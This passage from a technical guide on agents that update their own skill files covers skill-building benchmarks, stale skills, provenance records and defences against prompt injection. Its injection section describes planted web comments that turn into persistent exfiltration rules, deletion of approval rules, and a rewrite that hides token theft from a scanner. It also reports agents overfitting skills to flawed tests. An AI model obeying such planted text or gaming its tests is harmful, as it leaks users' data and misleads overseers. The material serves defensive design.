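4. **Build tests.** A separate model session sees the task, its files and the agent's output, but not the agent's reasoning or code. It writes up to 60 tests, taking the expected values from the retrieved facts or calculating them itself.
5. **Repair.** If a test fails, the agent revises the skills, up to three times. Another model first decides whether the failure came from a bug or from missing knowledge. If knowledge is missing, the system searches again.

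To keep the benchmark's real answers out of this process, the system holds the real tests and solutions outside the isolated environment where the agent works, and a filter removes the benchmark's name from every search query. However, when the system asks the test writer for deeper tests, it also uses a single pass-or-fail result from the real tests. Yan and colleagues don't measure how much that result helps, so their claim to use no feedback from the target task is slightly too strong.

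Allowing more repair rounds can make skills worse. On SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning problems, the score was 82.7% with a limit of three rounds and 78.0% with a limit of ten, probably because the agent began fitting the skills to flaws in the tests. OpenSkill also keeps the latest version of a skill, even if an earlier one passed more tests.

### What OpenSkill achieved

On SkillsBench, OpenSkill came close to human-written skills with both models.

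| Model | No skill | Best other automatic method | OpenSkill | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 25.5% | 34.7% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 42.1% | 44.8% |

The averages hide large differences between fields. On software tasks with Opus 4.6, OpenSkill scored 59.9% and human-written skills only 38.8%. On health tasks it raised Opus 4.6 from 24.8% to 69.6%, but GPT 5.2 did slightly worse with it than without. In manufacturing it scored 0% with both models. Human-written skills got Opus 4.6 to 46.7% on the same tasks, so the model could do some of them with the right instructions, and OpenSkill didn't find or write those instructions. (GPT 5.2 scored 0% in manufacturing even with the human-written skills.)

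The benefit was much smaller on SocialMaze, where Opus 4.6 already scored 81.6% without a skill. Skills built without the web search scored 80.8%, and those built without the tests scored 80.6%. Only the full system did better than no skill, by 1.1 points.

Building the skills for one SkillsBench task took about 39 minutes and 749,000 tokens. That may be reasonable for a new skill that many agents will use, but it's a lot for a weekly check of one endpoint.

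Wang and colleagues later ran OpenSkill with newer models on a different version of SkillsBench. It raised Opus 4.8 from 45.3% to 51.5% and GPT-5.5 from 45.1% to 49.4%. OpenSkill had nearly matched human-written skills in the earlier test, but here they scored well above it, at 59.5% and 60.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did worse without skills, still gained 18.9 points in Claude Code and 11.0 in Codex. This isn't an exact replication, because Wang and colleagues were testing a rival system on a changed benchmark. But a team that read only the June result would expect a gain of 17 or 18 points and might get four to six. Teams therefore have good reason to repeat a measured result with the model they use.

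### How well the self-built tests matched the real ones

Yan and colleagues compared the verdicts of OpenSkill's own tests with those of the real tests on 84 tasks.

| | Passed the real tests | Failed the real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed OpenSkill's tests | 33 | 25 |
| Failed OpenSkill's tests | 8 | 18 |

OpenSkill's tests approved 58 of 84 results, and 33 of those 58 also passed the real tests, a precision of 56.9%. They approved 80.5% of the results that passed the real tests. OpenSkill's tests and the real tests agreed on 60.7% of the results. Rejecting every result would have given 51.2% agreement, because 43 of the 84 failed the real tests.

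Of the 25 wrong approvals, 12 passed most of the real tests. Another 11 were only partly right, such as a properly formatted file with incorrect numbers. The remaining two were completely wrong. Five of the eight wrong rejections happened because the test program itself broke.

A model compared OpenSkill's tests with the real tests on a sample of 15 tasks and judged that they covered 88.9% of the real tests' purposes. So OpenSkill's tests mostly checked the right things, but often not closely enough. They can catch a broken edit, but passing them is weak evidence that an edit is good. They should work best for facts with one clear answer, such as whether an endpoint accepts an upload.

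OpenSkill also does an easier job than an update run. It builds skills for a task it has already seen, and Yan and colleagues score them on that same task. It never has to work out which of 40 existing rules in a file a web page affects and leave the other 39 alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the skills still work months later.

### Skills that go out of date silently

*Repo2Skill-Evo* tests how well agents maintain existing skills. It uses the term "silent staleness" for skills that become outdated without causing an error. The harness still loads these skills, and the agent still follows them.

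For example, version 2.3.0 of Flask, a Python framework for building websites, removed a group of settings that specified which environment an application was running in. A skill written for version 2.2.5 mentioned those settings in its reference tables, written instructions and scripts. An agent that corrected only the tables would leave the old advice in the instructions and scripts.

A skill can include its own update check, but this adds work to every task. In the GitHub histories that Huang and colleagues studied, the developers of a skill called deep-research removed an automatic update check because it kept running after tasks had finished. The agent can instead read the software's source code each time, which avoids most of the problem but uses more tokens. On ten sample repositories, GPT-5.4 did equally well with only the skills and with only the source code, but it used about 52,000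 tokens with the skills and 273,000 with the code.

The main experiment covers 105 releases from 57 repositories, mostly of AI software. For each release, two models drafted skills for the old version, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. An agent then received these skills and the official patch, which lists every change to the code. It had 50 turns to update the parts of the skills that the patch had made obsolete, without changing the rest.

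To score the results, a script flagged the lines that each patch might affect, and people checked them by hand. They found 12,217 obsolete lines, with a median of 92 per release. The score combines two measures:

precision = obsolete lines changed / all existing lines changed

recall = obsolete lines changed / all obsolete lines

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a release makes 92 lines obsolete and an agent changes 100 lines, including 69 of the obsolete ones. Its precision is 69%, its recall is 75% and its *F*₁ is about 72%. It has left 23 obsolete lines in place and changed 31 lines that were not obsolete. The best of the six models did slightly worse on average.

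| Model | *F*₁ | Precision | Lines changed per obsolete line | Runs that reached every affected file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 1.01 | 75.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 72.4% | 1.01 | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 2.84 | 69.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 71.6% | 0.60 | 25.7% |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 73.3% | 0.42 | 10.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 74.9% | 0.30 | 9.5% |

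GPT-5.4 caught the most obsolete lines, 74.6%, but it changed almost three lines for every obsolete one. MiniMax-M2.5 was precise when it made changes, but it caught only 22.6% of the obsolete lines, and in a fifth of its runs it changed no existing lines. A team that judged agents only by how much stale advice they removed would choose GPT-5.4 and then have many unnecessary edits to review.

Telling the agents which files were affected raised the average *F*₁ on 20 of the hardest releases from 32.8% to 45.0%. Opus 4.6 still reached only 62.3%, so agents missed obsolete lines or changed valid ones even when they knew which files were affected.

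The score counts any change to an obsolete line as a success, even if the new text is wrong. Two model judges assessed the new text separately, and both gave Opus 4.6 an average of 1.38 out of 2 for describing the new interface correctly. *Repo2Skill-Evo* did not run the updated skills on real tasks, so the effect of the remaining errors is unknown. Newer models may make fewer of them.

The agents in the experiment received a complete and accurate list of changes. A scheduled update is harder in this respect because the agent has to find the changes itself, and an online service may publish only a short note about them. Every release in the experiment also made something obsolete, so the results don't show how often agents would make unnecessary edits in a week when nothing has changed.

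### When sources disagree

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that web sources may be outdated or contradict each other. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of contradictory sources by adding one conflicting document to the material for four tasks. Four existing skill-writing systems, including OpenSkill, each built a skill for every task. The conflicting advice became an instruction in 9 of the 16 skills, and successful runs fell from 58 of 80 to 35. An irrelevant document did less damage, getting into five skills. SkillAlchemy kept the conflicting advice out of all four of its skills, which is encouraging but not conclusive because there were so few tasks and its own developers chose them.

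The company with the export skill now has the same problem. On Monday 5 October 2026, its update run finds two pages about the endpoint in rule 17, currently *upload-v2*. In a release note dated 1 October, the provider tells customers to move to *upload-v3* before the old endpoint closes on 30 December. In a blog post from 14 September, a developer names *bulk-v3* as the replacement and says it accepts batches of 5,000 records.

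Wang and colleagues' rule, if applied strictly, would keep both new endpoints out of the file because the sources contradict each other. One mistaken blog post could then block a necessary update until exports started to fail. When one organisation controls a fact, it makes more sense to prefer that organisation's current documentation and then test what it says. A newer date isn't enough to show which source is right, since people can publish old information at any time.

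The agent should also look for why the two pages disagree. Here, the blog post says its author was using a preview of the service, and the release note says the provider renamed the endpoint before launch. Both pages may have been right when written.

A fixed script then sends 500 made-up records to *upload-v3* through a test account, and the stored file matches the original. The script doesn't contact *bulk-v3*, because contacting an address from an unknown blog is itself risky. The trial also gives no reason to change the batch limit in rule 12, since it used batches of the existing size.

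### What to record

The provenance entry should give a reviewer enough information to repeat the decision without searching again. Web pages change, so the entry needs the exact passage as well as the address. *ScienceCUA* (2026), which builds skills for scientific software, similarly keeps the source wording. It first organises the software's documentation into a body of evidence that an agent may rearrange but not rewrite, then derives skills from it.

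A skill also needs links to its checks and earlier versions. *SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps original sources separate from skills and links each skill to its sources, test records and past versions. The system turned 99 of 125 documents, scripts and other materials into skills, but the evaluation didn't measure whether those skills helped agents.

For rule 17, the update run could write this entry:

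| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed edit | Rule 17: replace *upload-v2* with *upload-v3* |
| Kind of find | Documented change |
| Source | Provider's release note, 1 October 2026; page address and saved copy attached |
| Exact passage | "Use upload-v3 for all new uploads. We will close upload-v2 on 30 December 2026." |
| Date read | 5 October 2026 |
| Conflicting source | Blog post, 14 September 2026, names *bulk-v3*; its author was using a preview, and the provider has since renamed the endpoint |
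| Check | 500 made-up records sent from the test account; stored file matched |
| Not checked | Larger batches; other types of account |
| Places affected | Endpoint file; example request in the upload script |
| Reason to adopt | The old endpoint closes on 30 December |
| Check again | When the provider's page changes, or on 1 December if nobody has adopted the edit |
| Decision | Awaiting approval |

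Each entry lists the places where a fact appears because agents in *Repo2Skill-Evo* did better when they knew which files to open. The next update run can start from that list, but it should still search for places the list missed.

A program can check that the saved page exists and contains the quoted passage. *Repo2Skill-Evo* used a similar check when preparing its skills, to confirm that the files and function names they cited were real. Its expert also reviewed the content, because an instruction can be wrong even when its citation is real.

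The entry belongs in a log beside the skill, where it takes up no space in the agent's context during ordinary work. The log should also include finds that the agent rejected during the update run. Otherwise, the agent could find the same blog post the following Monday and have to investigate *bulk-v3* again.

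## Keeping hostile web text out of the instructions

Anyone who can put text on a page that the agent reads during an update run can try to turn that text into one of the agent's rules. A successful prompt injection usually lasts for one session in an ordinary agent, but an agent that edits its own instruction file can carry it into every later session.

### Why an injection lasts

Suppose the storage provider's documentation has a comment section, and an attacker posts a comment telling AI agents to send a copy of each export to a "validation" address. An agent that reads the comment during a single job might leak one customer's data. If the agent reads it during an update run and adds the instruction to the export skill as rule 41, every later export leaks, which at 20 exports a day means 140 before the next Monday's run.

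Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that someone who can only place text in front of an agent that updates its own instructions may gain the kind of lasting control that otherwise requires tampering with the software before release. The attacker doesn't have to come back or keep any access to the company's systems.

The usual warning signs are missing too. The logs show 140 successful exports, so the agent has no failure to investigate in its next update run. A test that compares the stored file with the original also passes, because the extra copy doesn't change the stored file.

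Restoring last week's version from Git removes rule 41 from the skill, but by then the agent may have copied the advice into its memory, another skill or a scheduled job. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *EVOMAL* that coding agents exposed to planted malicious skills wrote malicious skills of their own on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. Three of the six models stayed infected after the planted skills were gone. The skills in the study were programs, so the rates may not apply to prose files.

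### When the agent checks its own edits

An instruction file may contain the rules meant to catch a bad edit. Say rule 38 of the export skill requires the agent to ask before it sends data to a new address. If the update job can edit the whole file, an injection can delete rule 38 one week and add a hostile rule 41 the next. A model that loads the file before reviewing an edit may also follow a hostile rule already in it.

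Lin and colleagues call this "optimizer-optimizee collapse", meaning that the system being revised includes the mechanism that judges the revisions. Safety checks take time and sometimes stop a task, so a job that keeps whichever version scores best will tend to lose them, even without an attacker.

A system can also trust an edit only because its own agent wrote it. Lin and colleagues tested this in the June 2026 versions of Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, using GPT-5. They ran 40 attacks three times each: ten against the agent's behaviour, ten against its secrets, ten against its availability and ten against its users' privacy.

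| Route by which the attack could become a skill | Safeguard on that route | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, installation from the public hub | Security scanner | 1 of 40 |
| Hermes, background review of the agent's own work | None by default | 0 of 40 |
| OpenClaw | Queue for the user's approval | 40 of 40 |

In one attack, the agent retrieved a document containing an instruction to send login tokens to an outside address. The background review turned the instruction into a skill with a function that looked like a routine token check but still sent the tokens out. Hermes's scanner missed this version too. Having a model rewrite web text therefore doesn't make it safe, because the rewrite can keep the harmful behaviour while losing the suspicious wording.

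The scanner's exact success rate is uncertain because the paper reports one in 40 attacks blocked when it describes the experiment, but five of eight in its conclusion. For OpenClaw's perfect result, Lin and colleagues counted an attack as stopped once it was waiting in the queue, and they didn't test whether a user would have approved it.

### A flagged skill and a remote file

Published skills already have this weakness. The self-learning skill on the registry skills.sh has the agent search the web, extract text from the pages it selects and write new skills from the result. In March 2026 the security company Snyk audited the skill and rated it a medium risk. According to Snyk's *self-learning* (2026), arbitrary pages "can directly control the agent", because their text goes straight into the context from which the agent writes instructions. Snyk was warning about the design and didn't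 report an attack. The warning would also apply to any update run in which one agent both reads the open web and writes the instruction file.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had agents follow text from its website without first writing it into their own instruction files. An owner joined by sending an agent a link to Moltbook's skill, and the agent then downloaded the skill's files. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reports that the skill also had the agent add an item to its regular checklist, telling it to fetch a file from Moltbook's site and follow it if at least four hours had passed since the last check.

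A change to the remote file can alter the agent's behaviour without changing anything on the owner's computer. The local file contains the same two lines every day, so Git shows no edit and a reviewer has nothing to approve. Whoever controls the remote file can give every subscribed agent a new instruction within hours. Willison warned that the site's owner might abuse this control, or that someone might break into the site.

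Soon afterwards, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how they edited a live post without logging in, so an attacker could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading. Moltbook blocked this access on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz showed this for posts but didn't test the remote file.

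A new company can also gain control of a site legally. Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook, and existing users could keep their access for the time being, according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. An agent that joined in January could end up taking instructions from a different company without its owner deciding that it should. OpenClaw has since retired the checklist file that Moltbook used, but an owner could put the same two lines in a scheduled job's prompt.

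### Limiting what the agent reads

The simplest defence is to have the harness block every site that isn't on an approved list. In the export example, this would have kept out the unknown blog that recommended *bulk-v3*. But the agent then can't discover anything on unlisted sites, which defeats the purpose of a broad search.

An approved site can still carry hostile text. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that a single web page may combine the owner's text with customers' comments, advertisements and hidden elements. The list of approved sources should therefore name particular pages, such as the provider's release notes, and leave out pages with comments. Someone also has to review the list from time to time, because a site may get a new owner or start accepting posts from the public.

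### Separating the reader from the writer

A stronger defence divides the update run between two model sessions. A reader opens the pages but can't write to the skill, run commands or see customers' data. It returns a form with fixed fields, and a program rejects any value that doesn't fit. For rule 17, the form might look like this:

| Field | Permitted value | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| New endpoint | Up to 30 lower-case letters, digits and hyphens | *upload-v3* |
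| Old endpoint closes | A date | 30 December 2026 |
| Source | A page on the approved list | Provider's release note |
| Batch limit changed? | Yes, no or not stated | Not stated |

The comment about the "validation" address can't get through because the form has no field for it. A field for general notes would let it through.

A value can fit the form and still be false. For example, a hostile comment might trick the reader into returning *upload-v9*. The program should therefore combine the endpoint's name with the provider's domain, which the reader can't change, so that a false name can't send data to the attacker. The trial upload to *upload-v9* would fail, and the old rule would stay in place.

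The writer drafts the edit from the form and the current file, without seeing any web pages. A script can do this for a change as small as rule 17. Web text can still reach the writer indirectly, because the provenance entry quotes the source exactly and the logs of past tasks may contain whole pages or customer messages. The writer shouldn't read either in raw form. The quoted passage can stay in a record that only the human reviewer and the program that checks quotations can open. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that a defence has to cover every channel at once, because an attack can go through any unguarded one.

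This separation loses information. If a footnote gives a two-gigabyte file size limit for *upload-v3*, and the form has no field for file size, the limit never reaches the writer. The writer also can't detect when the reader has misunderstood the page. Someone has to design a form for each kind of fact and revise it when it omits a useful detail.

### Limiting what an edit can add

Before anyone adopts an edit, a program can compare it with the old file. It should reject any edit that adds a link, command, tool, permission or data recipient, or that weakens a rule about when the agent must ask. This check would catch the Moltbook item, which adds a link for the agent to follow.

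A list of permitted changes is safer than a list of forbidden ones. For the endpoint file, the program that checks edits can accept a new endpoint name and reject everything else. A search for forbidden words would miss an instruction written in harmless-looking language, as Hermes's scanner did. The update job must not be able to change this program or the tests.

The drawback is that some legitimate updates will have to wait for a person. If the provider moves its service to a new domain, the correct edit looks exactly like an attack, because both send customers' data to an address the company has never used.

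### Quarantine and delay

The job can also hold an accepted edit for a week, then reread the source page and apply the edit only if the fact is still there. This gives the site's owner time to remove a hostile comment or regain control of a page. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices the attack during that week.

Waiting a week does little harm in the export example, since the old endpoint still has 86 days left on 5 October. The delay would do much more harm if the edit told the agent to stop using a software version with a known security hole, so the team needs a way to release urgent edits early. Until an edit is released, it should stay in a staging copy, outside the folders the working agent searches.

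### Compile-and-execute

Most web agents choose each action only after reading the latest page. Piet and colleagues, who work at UC Berkeley, object that this puts hostile text in front of the model at exactly the moment when it decides what to do next. They propose a design called compile-and-execute, in which a model writes the whole program for a task before it sees any web content. An interpreter then runs the program as written. For rule 17, the program could have four steps:

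1. Fetch the provider's release notes.
2. Have an isolated model fill in the form.
3. If the endpoint differs from the one in the file, send 500 made-up records to the new one.
4. If the stored file matches the original, write the new endpoint into the draft.

Text on the page can affect the answers in step 2 and therefore whether steps 3 and 4 run. It can't add a fifth step that sends customers' data elsewhere, because the isolated model has no tools and the interpreter runs only what is already in the program.

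Compile-and-execute builds on earlier systems such as CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. In January 2026, Willison called CaMeL the most promising direction, but he hadn't yet seen a convincing implementation.

Piet and colleagues went through the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and other sites, to estimate how many web tasks suit the design. They judged that a fixed program without any model could do 81% of the tasks, and that the other 19% also needed an isolated model to interpret text. No task required the agent to make a new plan along the way. Piet and colleagues didn't run an agent, so these are judgements about what is possible in principle. They also assumed that every site offers a complete programming interface, with a documented function for each action, but the real interface of WebArena's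 forum supports only a third of the forum's 129 tasks.

The main drawback of the design is that developers must build the missing interfaces and maintain them as sites change. Fixed programs are also brittle. If a user asks for "furnture", the program may search for that word, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would notice the typo and try again. Switching to an ordinary agent with full access when a program fails would bring back the original danger. Piet and colleagues instead suggest stopping with an error message, writing a new program without showing the model any page text, or asking the user's permission to continue with fewer privileges.

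### Learning new instructions

Compile-and-execute protects the task that is running, but an update run also affects later tasks. The program's last step saves some text to a file. Monday's update run handles that text only as data, but the working agent reads it as instructions when it opens the file on Tuesday. If the saved text includes rule 41, the attack succeeds even though the update run followed its program exactly.

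Piet and colleagues discuss a close parallel, in which a model builds an interface for a website. The model may have to study live pages, and a hostile review on one of them could lead it to write a function that secretly sends data elsewhere. Every later program that uses the function would then be unsafe. They recommend working from trusted material where possible, comparing what each function does with what it is supposed to do, and having a person audit it. They consider doing this across many sites an unsolved problem.

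The comparison works for instruction files too. The team can run the export skill with the candidate edit in a test environment, record every outgoing request, and reject the edit if any data goes to an unexpected address. This would catch rule 41 on the first export. It would miss a rule that applied only to one customer or only after a certain date, unless the test included that case.

How much protection carries over depends on what the agent is trying to learn. A documented change, such as a new endpoint, fits into a form, so only one value comes from the web, and the team's rule determines how the agent uses it. For a measured result, the team can write the options in advance. If a developer reports success with larger batches, the program might select a prepared trial of 1,000 records, and the results of the company's own test would determine whether rule 12 changes.

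A new practice described in prose doesn't fit either pattern, because its value lies in telling the agent to do something nobody had planned. Piet and colleagues exclude such tasks from their design, giving the example of an agent that reads a user's emails and carries out any requests in them. They also assume that website owners are honest, which isn't a safe assumption when searching the open web.

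They consider the ordinary step-by-step agent the better choice for open-ended exploration, and a broad search for new practices is that kind of task. The agent can do this search if it has no write access and no access to private data. It should output a list of pages for an engineer, who reads them and writes any new rule by hand.

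## Writing the edit without losing useful knowledge

Once an update run has verified a fact, a model has to put it into the file. The easiest method is to give the model the whole file and ask for an improved version. This is also the riskiest method, because the model can change or drop rules unrelated to the new fact.

### Thirty rewrites without feedback

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite skill files without feedback. They gave each model an expert's skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and asked it to identify problems and improve the text. The model's version replaced the original, and the process repeated for thirty rounds. Afterward, each model worked with its own rewritten skills, so the results could show whether the rewrites suited that model better than the originals.

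The study used three benchmarks. On SkillsBench, an agent loads a skill when it needs one, and each of the 87 tasks comes with a single preselected skill. The other two put the skill directly into the prompt and present one question at a time. LogicBench has 760 logic questions, and MedCalc-Bench has 1,100 medical calculations based on patient notes.

| Benchmark | Average score with the original skill | Change after 1 rewrite | Change after 30 rewrites |
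|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | −7.1 points | −14.6 points |
| LogicBench | 86.2% | −5.2 points | −14.7 points |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | −4.9 points | −11.1 points |

After thirty rounds, the models scored no higher with the LogicBench skills than with no skill. On MedCalc-Bench, they scored 78.7% with the rewritten skills and 81.1% with none. Every model ended below its starting score on every benchmark, although MiMo-V2.5-Pro gained 2.3 points (two tasks) on SkillsBench after its first rewrite.

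The direction of the change is more certain than its size. GPT-5.6-Luna had the largest SkillsBench loss, 23.0 points, measured from one attempt at each task. When Guo and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation 16 times, the rewritten skills did worse every time, but the average loss was only 13.2 points. Using 13.2 would reduce the six-model average loss from 14.6 points to about 13.

Guo and colleagues also had two models rewrite the customer-service policies of an airline and a shop, which work more like an always-on instruction file. After thirty rounds of rewriting, GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 72.6% to 18.9%. Because there were only two policies, a few missing rules could account for much of the drop.

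### What the models dropped

To find out what had gone missing, Guo and colleagues first measured each model's prior by having it write ten skills from the one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's file. They then split each original skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and code blocks. A judge model counted how many of the ten skills stated each item and checked whether the rewritten skill still contained the item's full meaning.

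The batch limit in rule 12 of the export skill shows the difference. A model asked to write a skill about exporting data might recommend sending records in batches in all ten drafts. But it would have no reason to choose a limit of 500, which the company's engineers learned from timeouts, so that number might not appear in any of them.

Across the models and benchmarks, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten drafts survived thirty rewrites, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. Guo and colleagues describe the second group as outside the model's prior.

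The likely reason is that a rewriting model has only two sources, the current text and its own prior. It may restore common advice in a later round after leaving it out, but once it drops the number 500, it has no source to recover it from. Of the SkillsBench items that models lost in the first rewrite, 30% of those within the prior were present again after thirty rounds, compared with only 6% of those outside it.

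Losses slowed after the first round. On SkillsBench, the first rewrite removed or weakened about half of the items outside the prior, but 19% lasted all thirty rounds. If every rewrite had affected half of the remaining items, only about one in a thousand would have lasted ten rounds.

Using a different model for the rewriting is unlikely to solve the problem. On average, 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's. When the two GPT models swapped their rewritten skills, both still did worse than they had with the original skills.

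### Testing whether the missing items mattered

A file can lose text without losing anything useful, so Guo and colleagues tested whether the lost items mattered by putting them back and running the agents again. They first removed any weakened versions of those items, to avoid leaving contradictions in the file.

| Benchmark | After 30 rewrites | Lost items within the prior restored | Lost items outside the prior restored | All lost items restored |
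|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 25.7% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| LogicBench | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 78.7% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |

Restoring the lost items outside a model's prior recovered twice as many points on SkillsBench as restoring those within it. This partly reflects how much text was restored, since the study's loss rates imply that each model had lost about 2,550 items outside its prior and 1,430 within it. But restoring both sets gained only 1.3 points more than restoring the items outside the prior alone, which is evidence against that explanation.

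In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues controlled for length by deleting the same number of words, up to a quarter of each original SkillsBench skill, from either the items outside the prior or the other items. For the two GPT models, deleting items outside the prior lowered the pass rate by an average of 4.6 points, while deleting the other items raised it by 0.6. Each version ran only once per task, and GPT-5.6-Luna's score varies by about four points from run to run, so this result could be due to chance. Together with the restoration test, though, it is good evidence that losing the expert's unusual knowledge caused much of the decline.

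### Marking the text instead of changing it

If the unusual items are the valuable ones, an agent might do better just by paying more attention to them. Guo and colleagues tested this with SkillDiff, a method that compares the original skill with the model's ten drafts and puts a bold tag next to each item missing from all ten. It also adds an instruction at the top to copy the tagged details into the agent's plan exactly as written. SkillDiff doesn't change the expert's wording, so removing the tags and the instruction restores the original file.

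SkillDiff raised the SkillsBench pass rate by an average of 4.8 points. All six models improved, but unevenly. GPT-5.6-Luna gained 12.6 points and Qwen3.8-Flash gained 1.1, which is one task out of 87. Without GPT-5.6-Luna, the average gain would be 3.2 points. It's unclear how much of the benefit comes from tagging the right items and how much from telling the agent to follow the skill closely. Tagging the same number of randomly chosen items would help separate the two effects.

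The method adds fairly little overhead. It takes 21 model calls per skill for each model, and it added an average of 129 words to the SkillsBench skills. The tags would need updating when the file or the model changes.

### What this means for a weekly job

About half of the average SkillsBench loss across thirty rewrites came with the first one. For the two GPT models, which ran the tasks repeatedly, the first rewrite accounted for nearly two thirds. Thirty weekly rewrites would take about seven months, but a team that waited even a few months to review the file would find that most of the loss had already occurred.

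Unlike this experiment, a real update run can test a candidate edit before adopting it, and it usually has a source with new information. The models in the study received no new source, though the two GPT models could search the web while rewriting. When Guo and colleagues repeated the MedCalc-Bench experiment with GPT-5.6-Luna, its accuracy still fell by 4.3 points with web search, compared with 7.0 points without it.

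A valuable new fact could make up for some lost detail. But in most weeks the export skill's update run will find nothing new, and if it rewrites the file anyway, it nearly reproduces the study's conditions.

### A sudden collapse

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had already described a more sudden loss. In that study, an agent rewrote its notes in full after every task on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

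This was a single case, but a program could have caught it by rejecting any edit that removed most of the file. The same check would miss much of what Guo and colleagues found, because their models wrote to a target length, and a file can stay the same length while general advice replaces specific details.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, called ACE, keeps the notes as a list of entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. One model attempts the tasks, another draws lessons from the results, and a third writes new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so no model has to reproduce the existing entries.

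Without notes, the agent averaged 53.3% across two measures of success on AppWorld's normal test set. Its average rose to 56.9% when ACE rewrote the notes in full, and to 70.3% when ACE updated them incrementally with the rest of the method unchanged.

Incremental updates protect existing knowledge, but they can still add bad advice. On a financial labelling test where ACE updated its notes without seeing the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. The notes also add to the agent's input. On AppWorld, the agent read more than twice as many tokens per task with ACE as without it, although caching can reduce the cost. Some of the notes' length may be unnecessary, since a limit of 10,000 tokens worked as well as one of 100,000 on the financial test when ACE could learn from the correct answers.

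### Choosing the form of an edit

| Form | What the model writes | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file rewrite | A complete new file | Can remove repetition and improve the order | Loses details unrelated to the update |
| Small edit | One addition, deletion or replacement | Leaves the other rules alone | Can target the wrong rule or make the file untidy |
| Dated entry | A new note with its date and source | Keeps a history of what the team learned | Leaves old and new advice side by side |

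Small edits are the best default. *SkillProx* (2026) prompts the model to edit a skill in place and "never redraft it wholesale". SkillOpt, another method for updating skills, also limits how much each update can change.

In *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026), a model repairs a skill by adding or deleting numbered lines, and a replacement is a deletion followed by an addition. The edits take effect in order, so deleting line 5 moves the text on line 18 to line 17, and a model that doesn't allow for this will change the wrong rule. It's safer to give every rule a permanent identifier and have the model quote the old text, so that a program can refuse the edit if the quotation doesn't match.

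Before adding anything, the model should also check whether the file already covers it. *SkillZip* (2026) sorts proposed changes by whether they repeat an existing requirement, add a condition or exception to one, introduce a new requirement, or make it worthwhile to combine several instructions into a shared rule. If a change only repeats a requirement, the file doesn't need another sentence. An outdated fact, such as an old endpoint, needs a replacement.

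Dated entries work better in a log than in the active skill. If rule 17 names *upload-v2* and a note dated 5 October names *upload-v3*, the agent has to choose between them every time it uploads a file. None of these studies tests dated entries on their own, so the main reason to use them is that they make decisions easier to trace.

A full rewrite can still be worthwhile when a file has become long and repetitive. *What Should a Skill Remember?* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rewrites that protected particular details, such as commands, ordered checks or formulas. A program restored any missing details. On 20 held-out tasks, choosing which details to protect based on the task and skill reduced total token use by 7.0% without lowering scores.

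That result doesn't contradict the study of feedback-free rewriting, because Xing and colleagues used test results from 66 other tasks to learn what to protect. In their experiment, a rewriting style that always prioritised workflow steps shortened the skills but raised the agents' own token use by 14%. An agent without the right command may use far more tokens finding it than were saved by leaving it out of the file.

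### Keeping a knowledge base beside the skill

An active skill has to be short enough to use, but the evidence behind it can be much longer. WikiSkill, the system that Tang and colleagues built, stores the two separately. It has three layers:

- **Raw records** of what the agent did in each task, which never change.
- **A wiki** of recurring problems, successful methods and past proposals, which a model updates after each round.
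- **Active skills**, which contain the instructions for the working agent.

Each proposal creates or edits one skill. If the proposal fails its test, the harness restores the previous skill but keeps everything in the wiki, including the failed attempt. In one example, an agent doing simulated household tasks kept picking up objects and putting them back. The first proposed skill didn't help, so the harness rejected it. With that failure on record, the model proposed a more specific rule against returning an object to the place it came from, and that rule passed.

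Skills written by Gemini-3.5-Flash led to an average score of 63.7% on four benchmarks with the wiki and 48.7% without it. The average with no skills was 40.4%. The version without the wiki also lacked the model that organised the lessons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from simply keeping a record.

Letting the working agent read the wiki during training reduced the final average to 60.9%. Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent was using the wiki to solve some tasks, which made gaps in the skills harder to notice.

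The export skill's provenance log could grow into a similar knowledge base. But an update run also takes information from the web, and a false claim left in the knowledge base could influence every later edit, so the team should be able to mark an entry as withdrawn.

### What deserves an entry

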